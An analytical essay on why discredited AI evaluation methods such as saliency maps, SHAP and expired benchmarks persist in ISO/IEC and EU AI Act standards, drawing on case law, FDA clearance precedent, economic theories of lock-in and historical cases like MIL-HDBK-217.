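| First review | Within five years | Within three years | No fixed date |
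| Confirmations without change | No limit | One recommended, for a life of about six years | No limit |

At a review, the national bodies vote to confirm the document unchanged, revise or amend it, or withdraw it. They can also vote to turn a specification into an international standard. ISO's criteria for confirming a document include its use in at least five countries, so existing use counts in favour of keeping it. The voters should also be satisfied that it needs no technical changes, but the directives do not require anyone to recheck the evidence for each method in it.

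These intervals are maximums, so a committee that wants to remove a failed method can amend the standard without waiting five years. In late 2025, for example, SC 42 was planning to amend its 2022 standard on AI terminology to cover AI agents, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

A correction in one standard may not reach the others that cite it. When a standard cites another document by year, only that edition applies, whereas an undated citation refers to the latest edition, including any amendments. The explainability specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, cites the terminology standard as "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", so the planned amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 will not change TS 6254 until SC 42 revises that too. If a standard cited a test method by year, it would still refer to the old version after the method's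 committee had fixed it.

### Fifty-five months for a list of explanation methods

The history of TS 6254, which describes methods for explaining AI systems, shows how long each step can take. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, an entry on a British website that tracks AI standards, dates the start of the project to 11 February 2021 and the committee draft to 16 June 2023, 28 months later. The final draft followed almost 21 months later, on 3 March 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) published the specification six months after the final draft, in early September, nearly 55 months after the project started and almost ten months past its due date.

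Adebayo and colleagues published their sanity checks for saliency maps in October 2018, 28 months before the project began. If the specification presents, without a warning, a method that failed those checks, slow publication is not the reason. The drafters had the results from the start, and the results were almost seven years old by the time they finished. A slow process also gives a committee more time to take in research. But studies that appeared after March 2025, such as the Bank Underground simulation of SHAP and LIME from June 2026, can enter the specification only through an amendment or a revision, and the first review is not due until September 2028.

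ISO sells the full specification, and the free preview ends in clause 6. The table of contents shows that clause 7.4.2 has about two pages on evaluating explanations, and clause 9.3 has about nine on post hoc methods, which analyse a model after training (saliency maps, SHAP and LIME are examples). Both clauses come after the preview ends, so the preview does not show whether the specification recommends any of these methods or only describes them, or whether it calls for developers to test them, for example by randomising a model's weights.

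Annex C, on "concerns and limitations", is also outside the preview. The final draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March lists the annex's headings, which cover human biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and communication. None mentions faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation correctly describes what the model does. The annex may still address it, since a passage headed "Over-interpretation" or "Misinterpretation" could well warn readers against mistaking a heat map for the model's reasoning.

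According to its public introduction, the specification provides a "list of approaches that stakeholders can use to comply with regulatory requirements". In ISO's drafting rules, "can" expresses a possibility, so this is neither a recommendation nor a requirement, though a compliance officer on a short deadline may not notice the difference.

The statement of purpose on the AI Standards Hub, written earlier in the project, does not mention such a list. It describes the overarching goal of explainability as improving the trustworthiness of AI systems, whereas in the published introduction the goal is to "evaluate" that trustworthiness. Evaluating trustworthiness places greater demands on the methods, since a saliency map good enough for finding bugs may not be good enough for an audit.

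The definitions in TS 6254 allow explanations that do not describe how the model reached its decision. An explanation can express a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which gives sufficient grounds for it "without assumption on the set of causes". If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, and the applicant's debts would also have been enough to reject it, the debts are a justification. Clause 6.1 also allows explanations for end users to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness.

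This can be reasonable, since an applicant may mainly want to know what to change. It becomes a problem if the lender files the same explanation as evidence of how its model decides. The drafters did define one kind of faithfulness, "behavioural accuracy", as how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. A justification could score well on this measure and still leave out the postcode.

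### An older report that is public in full

The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI, unchanged in January 2022. Its *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the text, which makes the report easier to check. The section on explainability mentions SHAP and LIME only by citing the papers that introduced them, without naming either method, as sources on explaining a model's decisions after training.

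One of its examples describes the high saliency of a gender feature in a credit decision as "a partial causal explanation" of how the algorithm reached the decision. This is a stronger claim than the research supports. For example, a feature can have a high conditional SHAP score even if the model never uses it.

The report also lists three properties of a good explanation. Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Consistency means that if a model is changed so that a feature contributes more, the feature's score does not fall. Selectivity means that removing the highest-scoring features sharply changes the output. An edge detector would largely satisfy the first two, because it produces similar maps for similar photos and its scores do not depend on the model, so they cannot fall when the model changes. Only selectivity tests the explanation against what the model does,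 and an edge detector might still do well on that test when a photo shows a single object.

The report's sources on explainability include another 2018 paper on evaluating feature importance scores, but not the sanity-checks paper. The drafters may have missed it, or finished that section before it became well known. The 2022 Indian edition has the same text, so it omits the paper too. If ISO and IEC revise their report, the Indian body will have to adopt the new edition separately.

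### The standards for the AI Act

The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, missed it. That month, Euronews (2025) reported that the work would continue into 2026, and the Commission revised its request in June.

The European Parliament gives the new deadline as August 2025, but *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's with the committee secretary's contact details, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the earlier one would have left about two months for work that the standards bodies already expected to take until 2026. But a deadline of August 2026 would have left firms no time to prepare, since the high-risk duties were due to apply that same month. The presentation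 projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the committees, took two exceptional measures to speed up the work, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the standard could be published without a formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

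Skipping the vote also delays the response to criticism. Under the boards' decision, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing as soon as the current one is published. Standards projects are confidential while under way, as ETUC notes, so the enquiry is the first chance for most outside researchers to read a draft. Even if a researcher correctly points out at that stage that a named test has failed, the standard could still be published with that test in it.

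On 23 October, MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several standards projects wanted the usual consensus-driven process back. They argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the standards bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that the bodies called the departure "exceptional" and defended it as a way to deliver on time. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan that was meant to take the concerns into account.

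The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties, citing the late standards as one reason. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have applied. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

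The postponement also protects older systems for longer. A provider that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Until they have to comply, the Act gives these providers little reason to replace outdated test results in their files.

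By 21 October 2026, one standard was finished and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament. The finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had reached an agreed draft on 14 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. If the others also take a year from agreed draft to legal effect, any that lacked an agreed draft at the start of December 2026 will not be ready when the first high-risk duties apply.

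In November 2025, EN 18286 was already at public enquiry, but the standards most likely to name tests were well behind it. JTC 21 was still waiting for a working draft on measuring and managing bias. Work on accuracy and robustness had just received a new scope, and a joint project with ISO and IEC on evaluating language-processing systems was at the committee stage. A committee also risks the most on these subjects if it chooses a test too early.

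### The chance that a named test has expired

The time it takes to write a standard can be compared with how long recent benchmarks stay useful. OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after four and a half months. OpenAI also called ARC-AGI-3 saturated about six months after its launch, although the test still distinguishes between models when they all use the standard harness.

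Suppose that a committee names one such test, and that the test is equally likely to expire in any month, whatever its age. If half of all such tests expire within m months, the chance that this one has expired after t months is

P = 1 − (1/2)^(t/m)

With m = 18 and t = 27, for example, P is 1 − (1/2)^1.5, or about 65%. The table uses three values of m. Six months roughly matches the quickest failures, 18 months matches SWE-bench Verified, and 48 months represents a much more durable test. The waiting times come from TS 6254 and EN 18286, which serve only as examples of timing.

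| Time since the committee chose the test | m = 6 | m = 18 | m = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (final draft to publication, TS 6254) | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| 12 months (agreed draft to legal effect, EN 18286) | 75% | 37% | 16% |
| 27 months (committee draft to publication, TS 6254) | 96% | 65% | 32% |
| 55 months (registration to publication, TS 6254) | over 99% | 88% | 55% |
| 63 months (committee draft to first review, TS 6254) | over 99% | 91% | 60% |

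A test that lasted as long as SWE-bench Verified would more likely than not be out of date on publication if the committee chose it at the committee draft stage. Choosing it at the last possible moment would cut that risk to about one in five, but the risk would keep rising until the first review. Even the durable test would probably be out of date by then.

A standard that names several tests is more likely to include one that becomes discredited. With m = 48 and a wait of 27 months, one test has a 68% chance of surviving. If five tests fail independently, the chance that all five survive is only 14%. Real benchmarks often draw on the same public sources, so they are more likely to fail together, and the true chance would be higher than 14%.

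These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The three benchmarks are well known partly because they failed so quickly, and they all measure the abilities of the most advanced models, which improve fast and train on much of the public internet. A bank's private test of a credit model may stay valid for many years. But assuming a constant risk may overstate the validity of old tests, because contamination tends to build up as people discuss the tasks online. The formula also does not apply to saliency methods that never depended on the model, because those methods were never valid.

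### The case for taking time

Standards bodies defend their slow pace mainly by pointing to the need for consensus. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, says that JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries and describes it as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen. In its presentation to the Council, the committee also said that the standards are the first of their kind and that many of the experts had never drafted one before. A small group would be faster, but a few companies could dominate it more easily, including some that sell the systems the tests are supposed to assess.

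Publishing faster would not necessarily lead to better tests either. A committee that could publish within a month would probably have replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro in March 2026, on OpenAI's advice, and would have had to withdraw Pro in July. Waiting would have prevented that mistake, but waiting helps only if the committee uses the time to check its choice. A committee that picks a test early and spends two years negotiating the surrounding text does not benefit from the delay.

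Stable standards also give providers legal certainty. The European Commission expects harmonised standards to give providers a clear path to compliance and a lower risk of legal challenges. A provider may plan its testing a year or more before a product goes on sale, and if the standard changed every few months, the product could fail to meet it by the time it was released. But providers need to know what they have to prove more than which test they have to use, so a standard could keep its requirements fixed for years while letting the tests change.

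Standards bodies can largely avoid the problem by prescribing a process instead of a test. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286, the quality management standard, as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A requirement to choose suitable tests, record the reasons and review them regularly still applies when a benchmark becomes obsolete. Such a requirement also fits the drafting rule that favours performance over design. It may be easier to agree on, which could help explain why EN 18286 was the first standard to be finished.

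A process standard leaves the choice of test to the provider, or to whoever wrote the template the provider uses. The provider can replace a test found to be invalid the same week, without waiting for a committee, but it can also keep one for years because it gives flattering results. An auditor who only checks that the process exists would find complete records and a signed review, even if the score no longer measured anything. To catch this, the auditor has to ask what evidence supported the test at the latest review, and know enough about the research to judge the answer.

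## How legal recognition, precedent and incentives protect a listed method

A failed test can stay in a standard for years because committees are slow. Firms keep running the test even when they are free to use another, partly because following a recognised standard changes who has to prove what.

### The burden of proof

In April 2013 Latvian inspectors obtained an electric lawnmower from the Italian manufacturer GGP. A Slovenian testing institute measured 87 mm between the blade and the rear wall of the housing, but the 2010 edition of the European standard for such mowers required at least 120 mm. GGP had followed the 2006 edition, which set no precise minimum. The distributor withdrew the mower from sale, and in 2015 the European Commission declared Latvia's action justified.

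GGP challenged that decision, and the General Court ruled in its favour in *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017) because the two editions overlapped. The Commission had published the reference to the 2010 edition on 8 April 2011, but the standards body had set 1 September 2013 as the withdrawal date of the 2006 edition, and the Commission had not published an earlier date. For almost 29 months, a manufacturer could follow either edition and benefit from the presumption of conformity.

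The presumption works in this order:

1. The standards body adds an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the law's requirements. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), written by national authorities under the Commission's chairmanship, the Commission cannot cite a standard in the Official Journal without an adequate annex.
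2. Once the Commission has cited the standard, a manufacturer applies it and names it in the product's declaration of conformity.
3. Authorities in every member state must presume that the product meets the requirements listed in the annex. This lets the product circulate freely in the EU, as *Public and private sides of harmonized standards* explains.
4. An authority that still has doubts can act against the product, but it has to prove that the product breaks the law's own requirements.

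The law in the lawnmower case required guards to be at "an adequate distance from the danger zone". The Commission had relied only on the mower's failure to meet the 2010 edition, and the court held that this did not clearly demonstrate a breach.

Suppose that a harmonised standard for AI lists a robustness test, a provider's system passes it, and researchers then discredit the test. The pass is then no longer evidence that the system is robust, but the authority has to prove that the system is fragile, and the research does not show that. The authority would need to test the system with a better method and be ready to defend that method in court. If the provider had not been able to rely on a harmonised standard, the same research would have left it without evidence, and the provider would have had to find new evidence itself.

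The protection extends only to the requirements in the annex, and KAN's *Presumption of conformity* warns that even a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect. Under the AI Act, it does not yet protect any test of accuracy or robustness, because the only standard finished by October 2026 covers quality management.

### What the law requires and what is convenient

Manufacturers are almost always free to use another method. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists a few exceptions, such as the symbols on medical devices, but otherwise neither authorities nor notified bodies may insist on a particular standard. The group cites a 2023 ruling in which EU judges confirmed that manufacturers may choose equivalent solutions, because requiring them to follow the standard would block even safe and effective alternatives.

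A manufacturer that chooses not to use a harmonised standard has more to write, such as a deeper risk assessment or an analysis of the gaps between its method and the law. In the lawnmower case the General Court called the alternatives to a harmonised standard "more onerous". Even using a newer edition of the same standard can create extra work. People commonly treat the latest edition as the state of the art, but it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. A firm that adopts an improved test early may therefore have more to prove than a competitor that still uses the old one.

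The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the AI Act's rules on conformity assessment as they stood before the 2026 amendments. Under those rules, a provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as face recognition, can assess the system itself if it has applied the harmonised standards, but must bring in a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard. A provider that skipped a required test because research had discredited it could therefore have to pay for an outside assessment. The easy way to avoid this is to run both the required test and its replacement, which leaves the discredited scores in the file.

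This pressure is weaker in hiring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Providers in these areas assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard, so those that don't follow one lose only the presumption of conformity.

A failed standard can lose its legal recognition. Under the EU's machinery law, for instance, a member state or the Commission can formally dispute a harmonised standard, and the Commission may then withdraw its reference or keep it with restrictions. Researchers and competitors have to persuade one of them to start the procedure. Firms that rely on the standard may resist. Biometric providers have a particular reason to do so under the pre-amendment Article 43 of the AI Act, because a restriction on one part of a standard would send that part of their assessment to a notified body.

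Since losing the lawnmower case, the Commission has stated explicitly which of an old law's standards it is repealing when a new law replaces the old one. This stops a standard from keeping its legal effect through an oversight, but it does not help if people remember the standard and nobody objects to its test.

### How dated references keep old editions in force

Many harmonised standards refer to supporting standards for their test methods, and a reference that includes a year fixes the edition. GNB-CPR's *Dated and undated references to supporting standards* (2022), a position paper from the European notified bodies for construction products, describes a "deadlock" in the citation of revised standards. Many harmonised standards dated from the first decade of the century, and committees had since revised many of the supporting standards they cited. The paper instructs notified bodies to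 use the exact edition cited.

The industry association Glass for Europe reports that the 2005 standard for laminated glass, EN 14449, refers to the 1998 editions of six documents in the EN ISO 12543 series. The committee revised all six in 2011, but nobody had revised and cited EN 14449 since then, so the 1998 methods still applied. Authorities and customers could not demand test reports based on the 2011 editions. A discredited method would have stayed in force in the same way, though nothing suggests that research had discredited the 1998 methods.

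Replacing a method under a dated reference requires one committee to revise the supporting standard, another to revise the harmonised standard that refers to that standard, and the Commission to cite the revised harmonised standard. Any of the three can delay the change, even without objecting to it.

GNB-CPR describes the choice between dated and undated references as one between legal certainty and continuous adaptation. EU practice seems to lean towards certainty. CEN's *Normative references*, a page of drafting rules, warns committees that the Commission may not want to cite a standard containing undated references. This is probably because an undated reference would let a private committee change a standard's content after the Commission had reviewed it.

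Undated references also cause problems when a committee deletes a method without replacing it, because the harmonised standard then refers readers to a document that no longer contains the method they need. GNB-CPR lists this among the cases in which notified bodies should meet and agree on a common approach.

Benchmarks would raise the same problem. If a standard had cited the original SWE-bench Pro by version number, providers would still have to run the broken tasks after the repaired version came out. If it had cited the benchmark without a version number, the repaired tasks would have applied to all providers at once, but the benchmark's owner, a private company, could also have changed what providers had to show.

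### Precedent in US device clearance

In the United States, an earlier product can serve much the same purpose as a listed standard. Most medical image-processing devices are in the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. Under the 510(k) procedure, the manufacturer chooses a predicate, a legally marketed device with the same intended use, and must show that its device is "substantially equivalent". The comparison covers design, performance, safety and labelling, among other things. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the FDA clears the device, later applicants can use it as a predicate.

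The rules require this comparison, but they do not generally require the manufacturer to repeat the predicate's tests. Special controls, the binding conditions for each type of device in this class, can create an exception. When the first device of a new type goes through the FDA's De Novo route, the agency's decision sets the special controls for all later devices of that type. If those controls prescribe a kind of test chosen for the first device, competitors that apply later have to run it too.

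Even without such a condition, repeating the predicate's test is convenient. Suppose the public summary for a predicate reports that its software found 90% of collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays. A new applicant notices that most of the patients in the set already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so software could score well by detecting the tube. On X-rays taken before treatment, the applicant's software finds 80%, but there is no figure for the predicate on such images, and the applicant would have to obtain and test a competitor's product to get one. On the easier set, the applicant's software finds 91%, which the applicant can compare directly with the predicate's 90%.

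An applicant can ask the FDA in advance whether it would accept a different test. The agency encourages such questions, but asking takes time. The applicant could also report both results, but that would show the examiner a lower number.

It is unknown how often this happens with AI devices. McNamara and colleagues did not trace which tests applicants took from earlier submissions, but someone could, because the public summaries name the predicate. Tests with a published weakness would be the most informative to trace. If applicants whose predicates had used such a test kept using it for years, while applicants with other devices of the same type dropped it, precedent would be the likely cause. Precedent can also preserve good tests, so repeated use of a test would not in itself be a bad sign.

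### The price of leaving a listed method

The figures in this example are invented. A firm can run a listed method that it knows to be weak for 5,000 euros. A better, unlisted method costs 50,000 euros to validate and carries a 20% chance that questions from the authority will delay the product, at a cost of 1,000,000 euros. The expected costs are

listed method: 5,000
better method: 50,000 + 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 250,000

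A firm that looks only at these costs chooses the listed method. Now add a penalty F for using the weak method, which the firm expects to pay with probability p. The choice reverses when

5,000 + pF > 250,000, or pF > 245,000

so the expected penalty has to exceed 245,000 euros, and the fine itself has to be much larger if enforcement is rare.

| Chance of a penalty | Fine above which the better method is cheaper (euros) |
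|---|---|
| 50% | 490,000 |
| 20% | 1,225,000 |
| 5% | 4,900,000 |
| 1% | 24,500,000 |

Legal recognition makes a provider less likely to be penalised for using a listed method. A provider that followed a harmonised standard has complied in a way the law encourages, and an authority would have to prove a breach before imposing a penalty. If the chance of a penalty falls to zero, no fine is large enough to deter the provider from using the method.

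Most of the gap comes from the risk of delay. If ten firms shared the validation cost, the better method would still have an expected cost of 205,000 euros for each firm. If the authority instead answered questions quickly enough to cut the chance of delay to 2%, the expected cost would fall to 70,000 euros, even if the firms shared nothing.

The first firm to switch may also bear costs that later firms avoid. Suppose that once the authority has accepted the better method for one product, other firms can use it for 5,000 euros with no risk of delay. The first firm would then expect to pay 250,000 euros and each later firm 5,000, so every firm has a reason to wait for another to go first. They might wait indefinitely, even though ten firms sharing the expected total of 295,000 euros equally would pay only 29,500 each.

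The example leaves out the main commercial reason to use a good test, which is that it finds faults before customers do. If relying on the weak method adds a 1% chance of a 30-million-euro recall, it adds 300,000 euros to the firm's expected losses. The better method is then cheaper even without a fine. Weak methods should therefore last longest where someone other than the firm bears the harm, such as rejected job applicants who never learn that the software misjudged them.

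### Theories of persistence

Economists and sociologists have studied for decades why organisations keep inferior practices. Their theories differ on what would make a method disappear, so they can be tested against one another.

The economist Paul David (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought the layout that typists knew, so the choice became harder to reverse as both groups grew. W. Brian Arthur (1989) put the general idea into a model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In a simplified version, n_A firms use method A and n_B use method B, and each existing user adds r to the method's value for the next firm. A newcomer's benefit is

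with A: a + r·n_A
with B: b + r·n_B

If B is better in itself (b > a), the newcomer still chooses A whenever

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / r

If B's advantage is worth 20 and each existing user adds 0.5 to a method's value, newcomers choose A once it leads by more than 40 users, and each such choice increases the lead. Which method attracts enough users first can depend on little more than the order in which firms happened to arrive.

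Other users of an evaluation method provide benefits such as free software, trained staff and past results for comparison. Lock-in theory predicts that firms will leave a discredited method once switching becomes easy. It also predicts that unregulated firms will keep the method for as long as regulated firms do, if switching is equally difficult for both. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) objected that there was little good evidence for a better keyboard than QWERTY, and that if one existed, someone could have profited from organising the change. Their objection also applies to AI evaluation, because a method is locked in only if a better one is available.

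In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) proposed a different explanation, that organisations adopt some formal practices because outsiders regard them as proper, and keep them separate from daily work so that they do little harm. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) added that organisations in the same field become alike because the state puts pressure on them, their professionals share similar training, and they copy one another when they are unsure what works. If firms include SHAP scores in technical files for these reasons, the engineers who produce the scores probably seldom use them to change a model. Comparing a firm's filings with its internal bug reports would show whether they do.

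In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that audits often reassure people more than they inform them, because auditors examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and the organisation learns to produce whatever an auditor can check. If he is right, a method that leaves a neat record should survive even if it measures little. An experiment could test this by giving auditors two files, one with a well-documented discredited test and one with a valid test whose results are harder to summarise. Power's theory predicts that the first file would pass more easily, so it would count against the theory if auditors asked more questions about that file.

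In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded to vague discrimination laws by creating policies and grievance procedures, which courts later accepted as evidence of compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues studied federal rulings from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished judges who only referred to these measures, judges who treated them as relevant, and judges who deferred to them without examining whether they worked. Deference became more common over time. For AI, the best evidence would be the order in which firms used a method and authorities recognised it. If firms were filing the method before any authority recognised it, and authorities later accepted it without examining it, Edelman's account would fit. If recognition came first and firms followed, the presumption of conformity would be enough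 to explain the method's use.

The theories also predict different reactions to the same event:

| Theory | A free tool makes switching almost costless | Leading firms drop the method |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | Most firms switch soon | Others follow once the old method's lead has shrunk enough |
| Ceremony and imitation | Little changes until respected firms switch | Others copy them quickly, at least in their files |
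| Audit as reassurance | Firms switch if the new method is as easy to check | Little changes while auditors accept the old method |
| Authorities adopt firms' forms | Firms keep the old method while authorities accept it | Authorities' views follow later |

The evidence for AI is thin and mostly indirect. The leading developers moved away from SWE-bench Verified within months of OpenAI's advice, which is consistent with imitation. The move also counts against strong lock-in, at least for launch announcements, because they left despite the record of past results. But the benchmark was saturated, so each developer also had its own reason to leave, and the move does not prove that they copied one another.

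The many untested SHAP explanations in Mainali and Weber's review are also consistent with imitation, but they are equally consistent with increasing returns, since SHAP is free and familiar. They come from research papers, which did not have to satisfy an auditor. The four-fifths rule moved in the opposite direction from the one Edelman describes, from federal guidelines into software.

The review of governance tools and the study of medical devices did not record how auditors or officials reached their decisions, so they cannot be used to test Power's theory and offer little evidence on Edelman's. To test Edelman's theory on the European standards, researchers would need to know which companies' experts proposed which methods. The transparency that the European Ombudsman requested in November could therefore help researchers as well as campaigners.

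These theories can all partly explain why the same method persists. A firm might adopt SHAP because its competitors had, keep it because its staff know the software, and file it because the auditor's form has a box for it. Finding out which reason matters most would still be useful, because a replacement that required no retraining would remove the second reason but not the third.

### When keeping a weak method is reasonable

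Sometimes no better method exists. After OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Pro, for example, a firm that deleted the score from its file might have had nothing to replace it with. A weak test can still provide some information. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are unsafe, and that a test flags 10 of the unsafe systems and 8 of the safe ones. Of the 82 that pass, 10 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to about 12%. This small improvement is useful, but it becomes dangerous if people skip other checks because of it.

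This argument does not support a method that never measured its target. If the test flagged a tenth of safe and unsafe systems alike, 18 of the 90 that passed would be unsafe, the same 20% as before testing. Nor does the argument support filing a heat map as evidence of what a model learned if the map looks the same after someone scrambles the model.

Firms can also fairly expect to know the rules in advance. GGP argued that manufacturers need time to adapt their products and production tools and to sell what they have already made. The General Court gave considerable weight to predictability. It calculated that under the Commission's reading of the law, about 200 fewer standards would have been available when the new machinery rules took effect, and lawnmower makers would have had no harmonised standard for about 15 months. Firms with legitimate products would have had to show compliance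 by the more onerous routes.

That certainty also meant that mowers with a blade closer to the rear wall than the newer standard allowed could stay on sale until September 2013. Whether it was worth this depends on how many people were hurt. EU product-safety officials had classed the risk of cuts to hands and feet as below "serious". A transition of more than two years would be harder to defend for a test meant to catch a severe danger.

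If an old test still allows fair comparisons with earlier results, a firm can report the old score alongside a new one but judge current performance only by the new one. Reporting both lets later readers link the two series, and it adds little expense if the old test is cheap to run.

Waiting can also be right when researchers still disagree. Guided backpropagation failed the 2018 sanity checks but passed a modified version of them in 2021. A committee that banned it after the first paper and readmitted it after the second would have made firms pay for two changes, both based on evidence that other researchers still disputed. A warning in the standard would have served readers better than either change.

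A disputed method is a poor choice for a requirement, or for the legal protection that comes with a harmonised standard. If a firm is only allowed to use the method while researchers dispute it, the firm has to justify its choice. Once a cited standard lists the method, a firm that follows the standard no longer has to justify using it, and an authority that shares the researchers' doubts has to prove its case against each product.

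## How other fields removed failed methods, or did not

Over decades, other fields have removed some discredited methods and kept others. Toxicologists deleted an animal test from international testing guidelines in 2002, and by early 2017 web browsers were rejecting certificates that relied on a broken cryptographic function. But the US Department of Defense still lists a handbook for predicting electronic failures that the Army banned from its tenders, and payment-card rules can still require the 90-day password changes that US government guidelines now prohibit. In the two cases where the method was removed, a replacement was ready and someone with power over the users stopped accepting the old method.

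### The military reliability handbook

MIL-HDBK-217 lets engineers predict how often electronic equipment will fail before anyone has built it. The Department of Defense published the first edition in 1961, according to the trade magazine VITA Technologies. An engineer looks up a base failure rate for each part, multiplies it by adjustment factors and adds up the results. For one type of transistor, the formula is

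λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

where λb is the base rate and the other factors stand for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. If a radio has 200 parts and each fails 0.5 times per million hours, the radio should fail 100 times per million hours, or once every 10,000 hours on average.

In *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, Peter, Das and Pecht (2015) object that the handbook's formula gives a part the same failure rate throughout its life, although manufacturing defects show up early and wear shows up late. The formula also leaves out software faults and repeated heating and cooling, which is a common cause of failure. Parts changed faster than the handbook did. When engineers extended its model for memory chips to a newer 64K chip, the model predicted a failure every 13 seconds.

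In a 1987 test of military radios from nine vendors, two radios had the same predicted time between failures, 2,000 hours, but one averaged 624 hours and the other 51. The most reliable radio ran for 6,903 hours between failures but had only the fourth-best prediction. Across all nine, the rank correlation between prediction and result was about 0.54. With so few radios, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

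The ranking matters because the handbook's defenders had fallen back on it. One of them conceded in 1990 that the handbook was not intended to predict field reliability, but its stated purpose also includes comparing competing designs. Pecht is not a neutral critic, because he helped develop the handbook's main rival, but Army analysts later reached the same conclusion. They examined systems from across the Department of Defense, found that the predicted times between failures were 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated ones, and concluded that the predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

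Since 1961, researchers had published data that contradicted the Department of Defense's handbook for predicting the reliability of electronic equipment, but supporters dismissed the data as anomalies or even as fraud. Meanwhile, contracts often required the handbook. By the early 1990s specialists agreed that it was severely limited, and in 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry ordered a general move from military to commercial standards. The handbook's last technical revision, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), is dated 28 February 1995 and marked "for guidance only". GlobalSpec's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), a catalogue entry for that revision, says that a contractor does not have to comply even if a contract cites the handbook as a requirement.

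The handbook stopped being a requirement within a few years of the experts' agreement, but contractors were still free to use it. In a 2008 survey by a Navy centre, 80% of respondents said they used it. The Army's 2011 regulation, *Army Acquisition Policy*, then barred the handbook and its derivatives from solicitations, the documents that invite bids, because its use "can lead to erroneous and misleading reliability predictions" (quoted by Peter and colleagues).

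In *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council panel of outside experts said it wanted to exclude every version of the handbook from further use. Its formal recommendation was weaker, describing "grave deficiencies" and advising the department to emphasise other methods when it reviews proposals, but not telling anyone to cancel the handbook. Nor does that recommendation name the Under Secretary of Defense in charge of acquisition, or that official's office, as responsible for acting, although seven of the panel's first nine recommendations do.

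The Department of Defense kept the handbook. Intertek Inform's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022), another catalogue entry, gives its status as current and lists a one-page validation notice from June 2022. The department's *R&M Engineering Contract Language for the MTA Pathway* (2023), which supplies model clauses for fast-track programmes, accepts predictions from "handbook data" in general. It classes engineers' estimates based on such data as high risk and says contractors should plan how to reduce that risk for critical parts of the system. But it also asks contractors to justify with data any deviation from the handbook they are using, which makes following the handbook's numbers easier than correcting them.

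### Ninety-day passwords

Organisations made people change their passwords on a schedule to limit the time an attacker had to guess or use one. A 1985 guideline from the Department of Defense expressed the idea as

P = L × R / S

where L is the time a password stays in use, R is the number of guesses an attacker can make per unit of time, S is the number of possible passwords, and P is the chance that the attacker guesses right. Halving L halves P. In the same year the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set a maximum life of one year for passwords in federal systems. Many organisations later settled on 90 days.

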